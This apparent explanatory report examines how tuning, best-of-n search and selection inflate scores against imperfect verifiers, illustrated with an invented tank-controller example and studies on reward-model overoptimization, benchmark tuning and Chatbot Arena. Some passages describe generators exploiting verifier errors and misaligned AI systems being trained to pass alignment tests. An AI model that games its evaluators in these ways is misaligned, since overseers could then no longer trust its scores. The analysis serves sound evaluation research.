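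Still, adaptive tuning can inflate the score far more than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the developer tests 40 extra sentences for the prompt, one at a time. None of them helps over all possible weather, but on the fixed set of days each happens to move the score one point up or down. Keeping one sentence that raised the score gains one spurious point, while keeping all 20 or so that raised it gains about 20, if the effects add up, and takes only one more run.

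This is a single adaptive step after 40 tests planned in advance. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that one such step can be enough for serious overfitting. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when they are fixed in advance, but it can grow in proportion to that number when they are adaptive and answered with plain averages. The expected-maximum formula doesn't cover the 40 sentences because it assumes that the developer picks one of the trials rather than building something new from several.

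### Trials that resemble each other

The calculation that gave 44% treated the 40 configurations as independent. If two prompts differ only by a comma, the generator will write similar controllers, which will succeed and fail on the same days. Trying both is therefore hardly more likely to produce a lucky success than trying one.

Shared luck raises or lowers every score together, so it can't help one configuration beat another. If the noise in any two of the 40 pass rates has a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the noise variance is specific to each configuration. The relevant standard deviation is then half as large, and the winner's expected inflation falls from 14 points to seven. The effective number of trials is between four and five, because that many independent configurations would inflate the best score by the same amount. Simulations in *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe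 Ratios* (2026) show that as the correlation approaches 1, the winner's unadjusted score becomes unbiased and the corrected estimates come out too low.

Several formulas estimate the effective number of trials from their correlations, but they can give very different results. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) divides the squared number of trials by the sum of the squared entries in their correlation matrix. For the tank's 40 trials, this gives 1.7. The Kish formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)·ρ) with ρ as the average correlation, gives 1.3. Both formulas give 40 when the trials are independent and 1 when they are identical, but between those extremes they don't measure how far the best score rises. Putting either value into the expected-maximum formula would make the tank's score look less inflated than it is. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) compares the trials' settings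 instead of their results, which would miss the difference between two similar-looking prompts that produce very different controllers.

Automated searches seem to repeat themselves a great deal. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), language models proposed about 100 trading strategies per search. Measured by how their returns moved together, these amounted to 10 to 32 effective trials by the Kish formula, and only six to eight by a method based on the correlation matrix.

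Gençay nevertheless used the full count to set the score that a strategy had to beat during the search, and calculated the effective number only afterwards, because a search can create correlation between its own candidates. Adding near-copies of old candidates would lower the effective number, and with it the bar for accepting a result. Near-copies also lower the bar if the developer estimates the noise from the spread of the scores so far, because scores near the average reduce that spread. When Gençay inserted 30 mediocre near-copies into recorded searches, this second effect alone lowered the bar by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio, even though the trial count had gone up. For the tank, it is safer to report the full count and give the effective number beside it, with the method used to calculate it.

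### "I only tried a handful"

The risk is lower for a developer tuning by hand, who may try only five settings rather than 40 or 1,024. If the bad prompt is equally likely to be any of the 40, trying only five of them reduces the chance of an exploit in the final run from about 26% to about 4%. That is still more than twice the risk of picking one prompt blindly, and about 40 times the risk implied by the reported budget.

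Even if a search tried only five equally good configurations on 50 probes each, luck would inflate the winner's pass rate by more than seven points, half as much as it would with 40 configurations.

People also tend to count settings when they should count combinations. Bailey and colleagues point out that seven yes-or-no settings make 128 configurations. In another example, they generated 1,000 days of random prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied only four settings (the day to buy or sell, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall), but these made 8,800 combinations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 even though the prices contained no pattern, and a test that ignored the search gave a probability of under 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

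A developer who changes the settings one by one won't run every combination, but each answer still adds a branch to the search. A script or an AI agent can easily run every one. Gençay's searches of 100 candidates cost about $1.80 each with one of the two models and took between 28 and 80 minutes.

Testing only a few configurations, with many probes each, protects well against luck. With five configurations and 2,000 probes each, the winner's pass rate would be inflated by only about one percentage point. But this doesn't protect against an error in the verifier. If one of the five prompts produces exploits 1% of the time, its 2,000 probes will almost certainly include an exploit, and a developer who goes by the top score will choose that prompt.

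## Telling a lucky score from an error in the verifier

More probes protect a developer against luck but not against an error in the verifier, so it matters which one raised a score. On fresh runs, a lucky score falls back toward its true average, but an exploit such as the late-venting controller keeps its high score.

A score that stays high on fresh runs may come from a better controller, an exploit of the verifier, or both, which makes the cause harder to diagnose.

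### Four checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, because a score that was mostly luck won't need the expensive ones.

| Check | If the score falls | If the score holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun with fresh seeds | Some of it was luck | The design is better, or the verifier is wrong about it |
| Enlarge the test | Some of it was luck, or the first cases were unusually easy | The score is precise, but the verifier may still be wrong |
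| Score with a different verifier | At least one verifier is wrong about this design | The design is good, or the two verifiers share an error |
| Test in reality | The world model or the specification is wrong about this design | The design works under the conditions of the test |

For the tank, "fresh seeds" can mean new seeds for the generator or for the weather. A new generator seed produces new controllers from the same configuration, which shows whether the configuration was really better than the others. To find out whether one particular controller was lucky, we can test it on new simulated days produced with a new weather seed. Rescoring the same controller on the same days doesn't answer either question.

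The fresh test also has to be large enough to show a drop in the pass rate. The lucky winner in the earlier calculation appeared to pass 44% of the time when its true rate was 30%. Testing another 50 controllers would give a standard error of 6.5 points, so the new result could easily be 37%, which wouldn't clearly show a drop. With 500 controllers, the standard error is about two points.

A different verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. A second simulator with the same valve equation will pass the late-venting controller too. The second simulator may also be stricter overall, so the developer should use both simulators to score some controllers that nobody selected. If those scores drop from 60% to 55% while the winner's drops from 97% to 61%, general strictness explains only a small part of the winner's fall. Luck could explain some of the rest, which is a reason to do the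 reruns first.

Only a real-world test can expose an error that all the simulators share. Such tests are usually few. Even 20 days without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% per day, at 95% confidence. It's often quicker to measure whatever the design depends on. For example, someone could time the valve with a stopwatch and find that it takes two seconds to open, without putting the controller in charge of the tank.

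### A trading strategy with tomorrow's returns

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, put an error into a test of trading strategies to see whether statistical corrections would catch it. The test used daily prices for 453 large American companies. Gençay allowed strategies to be chosen using data from 2017 to 2021 and kept 2022 to 2025 for a separate evaluation. One strategy, the "oracle", received each stock's return a day early.

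The score was the annual Sharpe ratio, which is high when gains are large relative to their ups and downs. In the first period, buying and holding all the stocks in equal amounts scored 1.15, while the oracle scored 34.7.

Gençay then applied Bailey and López de Prado's correction, which gives roughly the confidence that a strategy's true ratio exceeds the ratio that the luckiest of all the trials would reach without skill. The oracle got 1.00, the highest possible value. It also passed a test that estimates how often the winner of a search would fall below the median strategy on other parts of the data. In the held-back years, its ratio rose to 51.5.

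A larger trial count would have made no difference. In another of Gençay's searches, 102 trials set the bar at a ratio of 1.21. The bar rises roughly with √(2 ln N), so with the same spread of scores, it would take more than 10^1,000 trials to raise it to 34.7. The oracle's returns follow correctly from information that no trader could have, rather than from luck, and fresh data with the same leak gives it the same advantage. Even a complete count of trials therefore can't detect an exploit.

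The oracle is an extreme case, and Gençay presents it as a counterexample rather than a model of the subtler mistakes that occur in practice. A two-digit Sharpe ratio should make any reviewer suspicious, but an exploit that adds three points to a tank controller's score would look like ordinary progress.

The same paper has a case that looks much more like luck. A language model proposed 100 strategies, and the best had a ratio of 1.69 in the first period but only 0.18 in the held-back years. The correction's value, 0.86, was already below the required 0.95 before the strategy was tested on those years. Luck may not explain the whole fall, because the later years were harder. The ratio for buying and holding also dropped, from 1.15 to 0.60. Small advantages also take a long time to confirm. By Gençay's arithmetic, it takes about eleven years of fresh data to clearly distinguish a true ratio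 of 0.6 from zero.

### When more search finds worse programs

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, compared a verifier that makes systematic errors with one that makes none. Each of their 60 tasks had a hidden program of four simple operations on whole numbers, such as doubling or squaring. A candidate's true quality was the share of eight input-output examples that it got right. The execution verifier ran each candidate on the examples, so its score was the true quality. The learned verifier was a statistical model that predicted quality without running the candidate, using the program's length and which operations appeared in it, alone and in neighboring pairs. It was trained on 1,000 scored programs per task.

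A single random candidate had an average quality of 0.079. When the execution verifier chose the best of N candidates, quality rose steadily to 0.831 at 2,048 candidates. With the learned verifier, the predicted score also rose throughout, but the true quality of the chosen program peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 by 2,048, still slightly better than a single random candidate. The developer would have done better to stop earlier, but couldn't have known that from the verifier's scores.

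The fall doesn't always happen. Reddy and Karmakar wrote down their predictions, then repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs. This time, quality under the simple learned verifier leveled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. Under a stronger learned verifier, quality kept rising up to 4,096 candidates and reached 0.357, but this was still only 59% of what the execution verifier achieved with the same candidates.

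Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of real code. The judges read the code without running it, while Reddy and Karmakar ran it against real tests. Each problem had 32 samples from a generator that had not been asked to fool the judge. The weaker judge's score for the sample it overrated most was 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reddy and Karmakar used the test results to find these samples, so 0.53 is the largest average error a search could have produced. A search by score alone would often pick a sample that was less overrated.

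The standard account of the rise and fall comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge thousands of selected answers would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model define the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as verifiers. For best-of-n, the gold score R followed

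R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the generator's own output, and it grows roughly with ln n. The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β describes the loss that eventually overtakes it, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger verifiers had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

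*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how the amount of data limits useful search. In the model, the possible gain grows with the square root of either KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the verifier, whichever is smaller. For best-of-n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the data. Searching beyond that point can't add anything and may do harm. The paper's experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion, fit the prediction closely.

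### Normal errors and heavy-tailed ones

Random noise in the verifier's scores isn't enough to produce the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that for every extra point of score, expected quality then rises by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If true quality and the verifier's random error have equal variance, half of each extra point in the score is real improvement on average. The winner is then worse on average than its score suggests, but a longer search doesn't make it worse. Gold scores did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so another kind of error must have been involved. They mainly blame verifiers that fail outside their training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

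It also matters how common very large errors are. With a normal distribution, an error ten times the typical size practically never occurs. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such errors are rare but a long search will find them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyzed a selection that accepts only scores above some threshold and then raises the threshold indefinitely. They assumed that errors are independent of quality and proved two results:

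- If very large errors become rare fast enough, as they do with a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit.
- If errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to that of a candidate nobody selected.

If the verifier's errors are normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from both high quality and some luck. It most likely comes from a single enormous error if the errors are heavy-tailed, in which case the candidate may not be any good.

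*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows the same contrast in simulated searches of realistic size. With normal errors, the true quality of the top-scoring candidate kept rising as the search grew to 512 candidates. With errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease, quality rose and then fell in every setting between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. It did not fall at 30, where the distribution is close to normal. Even a verifier with a ranking accuracy of 83% failed in one setting where the size of the errors varied.

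Even normally distributed scores can mislead if bad designs have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of candidates at which the best bad score catches up with the best good one:

n* = exp((μ_good − μ_bad)² / (2(σ_bad − σ_good)²))

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If sound tank controllers average 80 points with a standard deviation of 3, and unsound ones average 65 with a standard deviation of 8, a sound controller outscores an unsound one 96% of the time. But n* is only about 90. If the unsound controllers' standard deviation were 7 instead, n* would be about 1,100. A developer with rough estimates of these numbers can't use the formula to choose a safe cap.

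It is unclear how often real verifiers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one of their tests was ambiguous. Both of their results also require errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for best-of-n, because for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores the winning score can grow only as a power of ln n. This limits how high the score goes but doesn't determine how much of it is real. The tank's score can't exceed 100%, which rules out enormous errors, but a controller that vents late and scores 100% still beats a sound one that scores 97%.

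Large errors are rare, so a random sample of controllers will probably miss them. The developer should therefore give the most demanding checks to the designs with the highest scores. Reddy and Karmakar found some support for this when they retrained their learned verifier on true results. In the small simulation, running 150 programs that the verifier had selected improved it slightly more than running 1,500 random ones. The advantage disappeared in their tests on real code, and they don't yet know why. Their follow-up experiments ruled out two explanations, including that the verifier was too weak.

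### Passing a test and having the highest score

A developer can set a pass mark in advance and accept the first design that reaches it, instead of keeping the design with the highest score. AI safety researchers have debated a version of this choice for tests that detect misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

In the standard example, a developer has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned system, and a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned systems. If the developer trains the system to pass the test, and a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every system then passes, so a system that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

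The other option is to train without the test and apply it only at the end. If the system fails, the developer discards it and picks another method at random. Out of 1,000 methods, 100 produce aligned systems, of which 90 pass. The other 900 produce misaligned systems, and 90 of those also pass. A system that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Retrying doesn't change the 50% chance that a passing attempt is aligned. Each attempt is an independent draw from the same list, with a 9% chance of being aligned and passing and a 9% chance of being misaligned and passing. A pass on the fortieth attempt is therefore as likely to be aligned as a pass on the first, and under these assumptions leaving the failures out of the report does no harm.

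Keeping the highest score doesn't have this protection. Suppose the same percentages apply to the tank, and out of every 100 configurations, nine sound and nine unsound ones reach the pass mark. Three of the unsound ones use an exploit that outscores everything else. The first configuration to pass still has a 50% chance of being sound. But if the developer tries 40 and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that none uses the exploit is 0.97^40, or 30%. If the other passing configurations have similar scores, the winner is sound only about 18% of the time. With 100 configurations, that chance falls to 3%. Without the exploit, and with well-behaved errors, the highest score could be better evidence than a bare pass, so the answer again depends on the largest errors.

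Reddy and Karmakar also trained a small language model to write code that a fixed learned verifier would score highly. The share of real tests passed rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, while the verifier's score went up. This was a single run with a deliberately weak verifier. Gao and colleagues found less difference between training and best-of-n selection, which gave similar gold scores at the same verifier score. That fits the tank example, because both methods push for the highest score rather than stopping at a pass mark.

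### Objections to the 50%

The example assumes a good test and a fair number of good ideas. If only 1% of methods work and an aligned system is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Passing five such tests would raise it to about 24% if their errors were independent. Five simulators that use the same valve equation would share any error in it, so they would count as one test.

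Ideas also tend to succeed or fail together, because the same people think of them and they rest on the same assumptions. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is only 19%, because the failures suggest that none of the methods work. A reader would then need to know how many attempts failed.

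Developers use what they learn from each failure to revise the design, so their attempts aren't independent draws. This is the most serious problem for anyone tuning a generator. If these revisions get half of the failing designs past the test without making any of them sound, the 50% falls to 16%. If they get all of them past it, the figure returns to 10%, as if the developer had trained against the test. Supporters of the original argument accept that real validation works partly like this, but reply that it is still much closer to random retrying than training is, and that overfitting to validation data has been a much smaller problem in practice.

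A published reply questions whether keeping the test out of training is always better in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being sound after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of sound designs / pass rate of unsound designs)

Using the test during development can change both factors on the right. It usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also lead to better designs. If tuning raised the share of sound configurations from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, a design that passed would be sound 60% of the time, which is higher than 50%. The reply therefore rejects both always training on the test and never training on it as general rules. It recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to identify and drop bad methods.

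The sentence about heat in the tank's prompt may have helped in this way. But the developer can't use the verifier's scores to show that the share of sound controllers went up, because the scores would also rise if the new prompt had only made the exploit more common. Scoring some controllers from before and after the change with a simulator that models the valve correctly would help to distinguish a real improvement from more frequent use of the exploit.

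## How much tuning has inflated scores where it was measured

Most of the tank's figures are invented, but researchers have measured the effect of tuning on real benchmarks, usually by selecting from the same models in two different ways. These benchmarks have correct answers that don't depend on a simulator, so the studies mostly measure luck, and we learn little from them about errors in a verifier. The measured effects range from about a tenth of a percentage point to ten points or more.

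### Choosing on the test set

Machine-learning developers normally divide their data into three sets. They train models on one, choose a configuration on another (the validation set) and report accuracy on the last (the test set). Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much a developer gains by choosing on the test set instead. They used five benchmarks with eight models each, and repeated this procedure 30 times per model:

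1. Divide the data anew into training, validation and test sets, the last two of equal size.
2. Draw 30 random configurations, each with its own seed, and train the model with each.
3. Find the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.
4. Compare the test accuracy of these two winners.

This took 36,000 training runs. The difference in test accuracy is the score inflation. Both winners come from the same 30 trained models, so a configuration that is really better can win under either method.

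| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (percentage points) | Expected from luck if configurations were independent and equally good | Repetitions with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 26% |
| MNIST-1D (digits turned into signals) | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 41% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 13% |
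| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 48% |

The figures for expected luck, which are not from the paper, come from applying the expected-maximum formula to the standard error of an accuracy measured on that many examples. The actual inflation was between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives. When there was no inflation, it was nearly always because both methods had picked the same configuration.

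Fregonara and colleagues found statistically significant inflation for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. It appeared after about three configurations on four of the benchmarks and after about 13 on CIFAR-10. These numbers aren't safe limits for a developer, though. Inflation measured this way can't be negative, because the test-set winner has the best test score by definition. Under the paper's criterion, inflation counts as significant if the two winners score differently in at least four of the 30 repetitions, however small the difference.

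The paper calls the effect small relative to other noise. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the average inflation was below the standard deviation of the honestly tuned scores across repetitions. However, every repetition used a new test set, and these standard deviations are close to what the size of the test set alone would produce. On MRPC, for example, they were 1.2 to 1.4 points, and a test of 750 examples has a standard error of about 1.3. So the inflation was usually less than one standard error of the test. That is reassuring for a single result, but averaging over many results removes only the ordinary noise, because selection always pushes the score up.

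### The number of seeds

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) covers many more datasets but simpler models. It uses 2,047 tabular datasets from public collections, each with two classes to predict and between 100 and 946,799 rows. Roth ran each dataset through a correct procedure and through the same procedure with one deliberate mistake, then compared the resulting AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

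The paper gives two different figures for choosing the best of ten seeds. One experiment compared the best of the ten with their average and found a gain of 0.045. The other varied the number of seeds on 1,965 datasets and reported two types of model separately. Logistic regression gives the same result with every seed, so it gained nothing. Random forests, which combine many decision trees built with random choices, gained as follows:

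| Seeds tried | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 |

Roth fits a logarithmic curve to these five figures. The expected-maximum formula fits them equally well. With a standard deviation of 0.0104 between seeds, it reproduces all five to the nearest thousandth, so the seeds behaved like independent draws on these datasets. Going from ten seeds to 100 added only another 0.010.

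A gain of 0.045 from ten seeds would need a standard deviation nearly three times as large. Roth doesn't explain why the two experiments differ, and the discussion uses both figures for datasets of typical size. The 0.016 figure is better to quote, because it comes from a known type of model and fits the results for other numbers of seeds.

Even 0.016 probably overstates the gain on a typical dataset. In a control experiment, Roth found a median standard deviation of only 0.0027 between random-forest seeds. With that spread, picking the best of ten seeds would gain about 0.004. The average gain is presumably higher because seeds matter far more on some datasets than on most.

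### The size of the test

The clearest evidence on test size comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who also rescored their selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs from the same source. The models chosen by test score no longer beat those chosen by validation score, averaging 86.12% accuracy against 86.16%, as expected if their earlier advantage was luck.

Choosing among the same models by their scores on CIFAR-10.1 itself gained about 0.4 points over the validation winners, more than three times the 0.12 points gained on the original test set of 11,040 images. CIFAR-10.1 is smaller and harder, so its standard error is about 3.4 times as large, which is enough to explain the larger gain.

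Roth tested the effect of dataset size by taking random subsamples of the larger datasets. Roth used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each row once, so the number of rows is also the size of the test. Choosing the best of ten seeds gained 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.060 with 500 and 0.059 with 2,000, but only 0.007 with 5,000. Roth concludes that the inflation from seeds vanishes by 5,000 rows.

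That threshold is doubtful, because the datasets changed along with the number of rows. The results up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets, but only 152 of those were large enough for the tests at 5,000 and 10,000 rows. The gain from luck should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000. On the 152 larger datasets, the gain fell from 0.0073 at 5,000 rows to 0.0050 at 10,000, almost exactly the expected decrease. Larger tests do reduce the inflation, but the sudden drop at 5,000 rows probably has more to do with which datasets were left.

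In these larger experiments, a configuration could gain a point or two without being unusually lucky. By contrast, on the 30-problem mathematics test, the best of 16 seeds beat the average by about ten points, because a few extra correct answers change the score a lot on a test that short.

### Similar configurations and real differences

Fregonara and colleagues found less inflation than the formula for independent configurations gives. One likely reason is that models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, as the researchers note from earlier research, so 30 configurations amount to fewer than 30 independent trials.

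The other is that some configurations really are better. If one of the 30 has a much better learning rate than the rest, it will probably score highest on both the validation set and the test set, regardless of luck. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D model with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples. The two methods still chose the same configuration in 16 of the 30 repetitions, about as often as in the main experiment.

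Measured inflation also depends on the baseline. In one of Roth's experiments, a simulated researcher scored ten configurations, drawn from a pool of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, on the test data and kept the best. This raised AUC by 0.040 over a configuration picked at random, which could easily be a poor one. Tuning on validation data would also have improved on a random pick, so some of the 0.040 is real improvement.

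Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain on datasets of typical size, treating the gain from choosing a seed as pure luck and using the larger figure of 0.045. With the 0.016 from the other experiment, luck would account for about 40%. On datasets with 100,000 rows, the best of ten configurations still gained about 0.035, and Roth attributes over 90% of that to real differences between the models.

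Another result is hard to interpret as selection. Choosing among algorithms gained 0.013 in AUC whether the pool contained one algorithm or 11. Roth attributes the constant gain to the similarity of the algorithms' errors, but a pool of one leaves no choice to make, so something else must have differed between the two procedures.

### When everyone tunes

In the study by Fregonara and colleagues, choosing configurations on the test set hardly changed the models' rankings. On three of the five benchmarks, the eight models ranked in the same order whether their configurations were chosen on validation or test data. On the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, and their scores differed by much less than the noise. The best model stayed the same on all five. Fregonara and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should report test-set tuning openly, because comparisons remain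 useful if everyone tunes the same way.

In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues looked for overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They built new test sets by following the original collection process, because developers had been reusing the old ones for years. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed the same. They attribute most of the fall to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting.

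The unchanged order doesn't rule out overfitting, because the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues show that tuning on test data can raise all the models' scores by similar amounts. The size of the fall is more informative. On a test of 10,000 images, a model with 94% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so even the luckiest of a million equally good, independent models should gain less than 1.3 points by chance. Adaptive tuning can exceed that limit, but it would have to do so by a wide margin to explain most of these falls, so differences in the images seem more likely to be the main cause. Fregonara and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also found little overfitting on popular benchmarks.

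### When only some developers tune

Rankings are less reliable when developers tune in different ways. We can see this in the scores published by Fregonara and colleagues by comparing one model's test-tuned score with another's validation-tuned score. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa leads RoBERTa by 86.2% to 86.0% when both are tuned on the validation set. If only RoBERTa is tuned on the test set, it takes the lead with 87.1%. The runner-up would overtake the leader in this way on three of the five benchmarks.

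Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the platform gave some developers more opportunity to select than others, by letting them test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred.

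Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google over the whole period. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

The researchers didn't have the private variants' final scores, so they couldn't measure how much selection raised any company's published score. Instead, they estimated the possible gain by simulating variants whose true skill varied around an average score of 1,200. The paper's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box in the same section gives about 100 points from ten. Choosing from more variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both be right for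 the same simulation. Either way, some of the gain would be real, because some of the simulated variants were better than others.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the leaderboard itself, submitting two identical copies of a model with 8 billion parameters without telling the platform that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points in either direction. The 17-point difference can only be luck, and four other models ranked between the two copies.

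If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The higher-scoring of two identical copies should then score about six points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 22 points too high. These figures only roughly indicate how much Meta might have gained from luck, since its variants weren't identical and may have received more or fewer votes.

In the other half of the experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real. It is legitimate to test several versions to choose the best, but a reader comparing the winner with a model submitted once needs to know that another version was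 tested.

### What the developer learns from each trial

The experiments by Fregonara and colleagues probably understate how much an attentive developer could inflate scores. They drew all 30 configurations at random, so no score influenced the next configuration. They acknowledge that someone who tunes by hand and learns from earlier results could produce more inflation.

They also measured the extreme case by training models directly on the test examples, which raised accuracy to between 98.9% and 100%. Choosing among 30 configurations gained less than a tenth of the difference between honest accuracy and this maximum. A single accuracy score contains very little information about individual test examples, whereas a model trained on the examples can memorize their answers.

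Companies that run models on Chatbot Arena receive the prompts as well as a score. Singh and colleagues raised their share of the prompts from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Old prompts can help with future tests, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate the value of this information, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. They then used another language model to judge its answers to 500 Arena prompts against a rival model's.

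| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on Arena prompts was much larger than luck could produce, and it didn't carry over to general knowledge. Some of it may be real improvement at answering the questions Arena's visitors ask, but the experiment doesn't distinguish that improvement from learning what the judge prefers.

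A tank developer who reads the verifier's logs is in a similar position. Knowing that a controller passed 87% of days is little help in raising the score, but a list of the failed days, with the pressure at each moment, is enough to write a prompt for exactly those days.

### Using these results for a verifier

The measurements of luck apply best to a verifier that tests each design on a limited number of random cases. Suppose the tank's developer tries 40 configurations, generates one controller with each, and has the verifier score every controller on the same 500 simulated days. If a typical controller passes 85% of days, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the expected-maximum formula gives 3.5 points of inflation. Fregonara and colleagues' experiments suggest that the real inflation might be a quarter to a half of this, or about 0.9 to 1.7 points. With 10,000 days, this adjusted estimate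 would be under half a point.

This discount would be unsafe for seeds, because those in Roth's experiment behaved like independent draws. It would also be unsafe for a developer who bases each configuration on the scores of earlier ones. In both cases, the full 3.5 points is a better starting estimate, and adaptive tuning could exceed it.

None of these figures covers the faulty valve, because a late-venting controller's advantage, unlike the one on CIFAR-10, would persist on a fresh test. The finding about rankings doesn't carry over either. If two developers tune equally hard against the tank's simulator, the one whose generator writes late-venting controllers more often may rank first, even if its controllers are worse on the real tank.

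None of these studies measured what happens when people tune a generator against a verifier with a faulty world model. Khattar and colleagues used a faulty simulator in their robot experiments, but they varied the number of candidates and kept the configuration fixed.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the paired design of Fregonara and colleagues. They would score every configuration with both a faulty simulator and a correct one, and select a winner with each. Scoring both winners with the correct simulator would show how much the fault had lowered the winner's real quality. Scoring the faulty simulator's winner with both simulators on fresh cases would show how much the fault had inflated its score. To match the tank developer's situation, someone would have to choose each new configuration after seeing the faulty simulator's earlier scores, because a random search would not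 adapt to them.

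## Keeping a record of every trial

Correcting a score for luck requires the number of trials and usually each trial's score. It's easier to have software record each trial as it happens than to reconstruct the list afterwards. The record also helps trace exploits. If someone later finds the fault in the tank's simulator, they can look up which prompt change made late-venting controllers common.

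### A single entry point

A log is complete only if nobody can get a score without leaving an entry. The simplest arrangement is to run the verifier on a separate server and give neither the developer nor the generator a copy. For each request, the server does four things in order:

1. It writes an entry with the configuration, the candidates and the time.
2. It scores the candidates.
3. It adds the scores to the log.
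4. It returns the scores, but only if step 3 succeeded.

Step 1 comes before the scoring because a run can crash, or a developer who sees poor partial results may stop it early. In either case, the unfinished entry stays in the log.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably language models work as measuring instruments, used such a log. Its software made entries before and after every network call, recording the exact request and response, the times and the number of retries. After a run, it computed a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that later edits would show. Both of the study's main experiments had flawless execution records but failed the reliability thresholds set in advance. Similarly, a perfect log of the tank's trials wouldn't make the simulated valve more accurate.

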